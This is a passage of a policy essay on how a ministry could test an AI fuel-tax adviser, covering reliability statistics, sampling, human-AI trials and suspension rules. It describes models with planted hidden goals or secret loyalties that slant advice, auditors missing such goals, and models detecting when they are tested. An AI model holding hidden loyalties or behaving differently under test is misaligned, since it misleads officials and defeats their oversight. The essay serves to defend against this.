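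A model that answers an easy question correctly once may get it wrong when asked again or when the question is changed slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. All five could answer every group correctly at least some of the time, so they failed more from unreliability than from lack of ability.

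These results overstate how often a fuel tax adviser would make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors involved reading images. However, a ministry that pastes in charts of oil prices should test the adviser on charts. Reliability also varied between models. The gap between getting a group right at least once and getting it right consistently ranged from 8 points for the best model to 80 for the worst, so a ministry that chooses a smaller model to save money may get a much less reliable one.

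Small error rates add up in a briefing. If it contains 20 claims and the adviser gets each one right 97% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is only 54%, assuming the errors are independent.

Economists can also give different advice to different ministers, but each can answer only one version of a question, so the ministry would need dozens of them to run the same test.

### Commission an audit for hidden objectives

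The same method can test for loyalties, for example by changing the oil company named in a fuel contract or the country at the other end of a pipeline. For faults that appear only rarely, the table gives the chance that testers who choose prompts at random will see one at least once:

| Fault appears in | 300 tests | 3,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
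| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 prompt in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If 300 tests found no fault, the ministry could be reasonably confident only that the fault affects fewer than 1 prompt in 100. If its officials send 20,000 prompts a year, a fault that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 will still slant about 20 answers. If testers notice only half of the slanted answers they see, they need about 6,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching that fault.

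Testers can greatly improve their chance of finding a fault by guessing where it might be. Suppose the adviser slants one answer in five about a particular oil company and gives unslanted answers about everything else. Random questions will rarely mention the company, but 14 questions about it give a 96% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. The ministry should therefore start by listing who would gain from slanted advice on fuel tax, such as oil companies, carmakers, oil-exporting countries and the company that made the model.

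Even professional auditors miss a lot. The investigator in *AuditBench* found only about a third of the hidden behaviours through conversation alone. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe another experiment in which auditors who could examine the model's internal numbers and training data found a planted goal, while the team that could only ask questions did not. A ministry rarely has such access, so before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, it should ask for an auditor to have the right to examine both.

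Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so the ministry should use real requests from its officials as test prompts and keep testing during ordinary use.

### Test officials and the adviser together

The ministry could test how often officials follow the adviser's mistakes or reject its good answers. It would have 40 officials each write 12 short recommendations on fuel tax, six with the adviser and six without, in random order. It would plant errors in some of the adviser's answers and tell the officials about this afterwards.

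If officials do better with the adviser than without it, but worse than the adviser alone, the ministry might keep the adviser and have officials review only answers that look implausible or could do serious harm if wrong.

The test should include realistic deadlines. If the adviser is wrong 15% of the time and officials catch 60% of its errors when they have two hours, 6% of its answers will still be wrong when they reach the minister. If officials catch only 25% of the errors when they have fifteen minutes, that rises to 11%. A trial without time pressure would therefore underestimate the error rate on the day before a budget by almost half.

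*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), British guidance from Government Communications that draws on the rollout of a chatbot called Assist, says reviewers need relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to challenge the AI. Planted errors can show which of these is missing. If officials miss errors even with plenty of time, they probably lack expertise. If they spot errors but leave them in, they may be afraid to contradict a tool their managers have just bought.

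### Decide in advance when to retest and when to stop

Test results apply to one version of a model, and the supplier may replace that version within months. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated. Judging portraits is very different from advising on fuel tax, and calibration improved in this case, but newer models in *ConfidenceBench* were not always better calibrated. The ministry should retest whenever the supplier changes the model, the ministry changes its instructions to the model, or officials start using the adviser for a new kind of decision.

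An institution that relies on an AI adviser also needs a rule for when to suspend it. For example, it could suspend the adviser if fewer than 70 of the last 100 claims the adviser made with 80% confidence turned out to be right. At any one check, a well-calibrated adviser would fall below 70 by chance less than 1% of the time, while an adviser whose claims were right only 65% of the time would do so more than 80% of the time. Other faults, such as changing a recommendation when only the name of an oil company changes, call for suspension after one confirmed case.

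A rule like this only works if the ministry can manage without the adviser. The economists should keep updating their spreadsheet and use it for at least one forecast each quarter. These forecasts also provide the comparison for the next round of tests.

Someone needs time to do all this. The team behind Assist thought of over 100 things that could go wrong, narrowed them to 33 priorities and met for 45 minutes every two weeks to review them. Without a regular meeting like this, a withdrawal rule may go unenforced while everyone keeps using the adviser.

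### What existing guidance would catch

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. In practice, officials would check a model's output against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, look for groups missing from the output, disclose how they used the model, and stay able to work without it. On fuel tax, these steps should catch an invented study or a briefing that omits rural drivers. But the principles don't include testing a model before a ministry adopts it. Officials would check only one output at a time, so they couldn't see whether the model gives the opposition different estimates.

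The British toolkit better covers the people who use the model. It recommends comparing the tool with humans on specific tasks and regularly comparing decisions made with and without AI, which could reveal whether officials accept too many errors. It gives the example of a researcher who asks only for evidence of a policy's benefits and gets a one-sided summary, but it suggests no test for this problem. It also sets no pass marks and offers little protection against a model with a hidden objective.

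Other proposals deal with simulations, in which a ministry has AI models play thousands of drivers to see how they respond to a fuel tax. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral evidence, simulate people without involving them, or use a simulation unless someone is accountable for it. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control the checks on it. Rural drivers who helped design the fuel tax simulation might point out that they have no bus to switch to, which an economist in the capital could easily miss.

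Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy tests don't work for such simulations, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for fuel tax, because researchers can compare predictions with the results of experiments, as Vivalt did, or with the effects of tax changes abroad. The objection is much stronger for a policy that no country has tried.

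| Fault in the fuel tax advice | CRAFT principles | British toolkit | Simulation preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study or wrong figure | Likely | Likely, if reviewers have time | Possibly |
| Overlooked group, such as rural drivers | Likely | Possibly | Likely |
| Overconfidence | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Different estimates for different parties | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
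| Hidden loyalty to an oil company | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Officials who accept the adviser's errors | Possibly | Likely | Unlikely |

These judgements come from reading the guidance, and nobody has tested how well any of it works in a real ministry. A ministry that followed all three sets of guidance would still need its own tests for calibration, changes of party and hidden objectives.

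### Who should do the testing

A minister who promised to cut fuel tax has little reason to check whether an AI adviser is biased in favour of cutting it. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the executive branch of the US government likewise has strong reason to detect a model that secretly serves a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to detect one that secretly serves the president. The executive branch also has influence over the companies that make the models. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each, and the government controls exports of AI chips and can bring competition cases. A company might slant its model without being asked, in the hope of winning a contract.

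One proposal is for Congress to set up a technical team with a legal right to test the models that government uses, either in an existing agency or by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Its proponents suggest that companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to build a secret loyalty into a model could resist by saying that the testers would find it. But auditors miss a lot, which weakens this argument.

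The evidence that governments would abuse their position is also thin. The main precedent cited is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court ruled that this was unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Pressing a company to delete posts is also very different from having it plant a secret loyalty in an AI.

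An outside body would have its own problems. Legislatures are political too, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls the legislature, so a body that answers to parliament may be less independent than it looks. An outside body may also be too slow. If it takes six months to test a model that the company replaces after four, its report will describe an adviser that has already been replaced.

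Access is another difficulty. Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models that many officials use. This would help, but it would miss the effects of a ministry's own instructions and documents. An outside body that could see those would also see confidential budget plans. Officials might also check the adviser less carefully once someone else had certified it.

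Dividing the work would avoid some of these problems. The ministry knows most about fuel tax, so it could run the forecasts and the trial with officials. National audit offices in many countries already see confidential accounts, so the audit office could hold a secret set of questions about parties, companies and the government. It could run them on the ministry's version of the adviser whenever that version changes, and publish the results. Having the audit office hold the questions would prevent the minister from choosing them and the company from training its model to pass them.

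### How much evidence a decision needs

Testing takes money and time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose wrongly cutting fuel tax would waste £200 million, and testing the adviser lowers the chance of that mistake from 10% to 6%. Testing then saves 0.04 × £200 million = £8 million on average, so a programme that costs £500,000 is well worth it. If the cut ended automatically after three months, so that a mistake would waste only £50 million, the saving would fall to £2 million. For a leaflet that would cost £100,000 to reprint, the saving would be only £4,000, so a careful read is enough.

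| Use of the adviser | If the advice is wrong | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report for colleagues | Someone corrects it the same week | Questions with known answers, spot checks |
| Forecasting next quarter's receipts | The ministry revises its forecast | Comparison with the economists, calibration |
| Advising on a three-month tax cut | Money is lost, but the cut ends by itself | The same, plus changes of party and source, and a trial with officials |
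| Advising on replacing fuel tax with a charge per mile | The new system is expensive to undo | All of these, plus an outside audit and a separate human analysis |

If every department uses the same adviser for small grants, the tests should be as thorough as the total amount of money warrants, because a small mistake repeated across many grants can be expensive. A decision may also be harder to reverse in practice than in law. For example, ministers can legally end a temporary fuel tax cut on the date they announced, but drivers will notice the price increase, and governments often extend such cuts.

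The ministry can't get the evidence it would most like about the charge per mile, because no short-term forecast can show whether the adviser is right about where people will choose to live in twenty years. It would do better to give the adviser a smaller role than to accept weaker evidence. The adviser can look for studies, list objections and suggest options that the economists missed, because officials can check all of these themselves. They shouldn't adopt a conclusion just because the adviser, or a consultant, has forecast petrol prices well.
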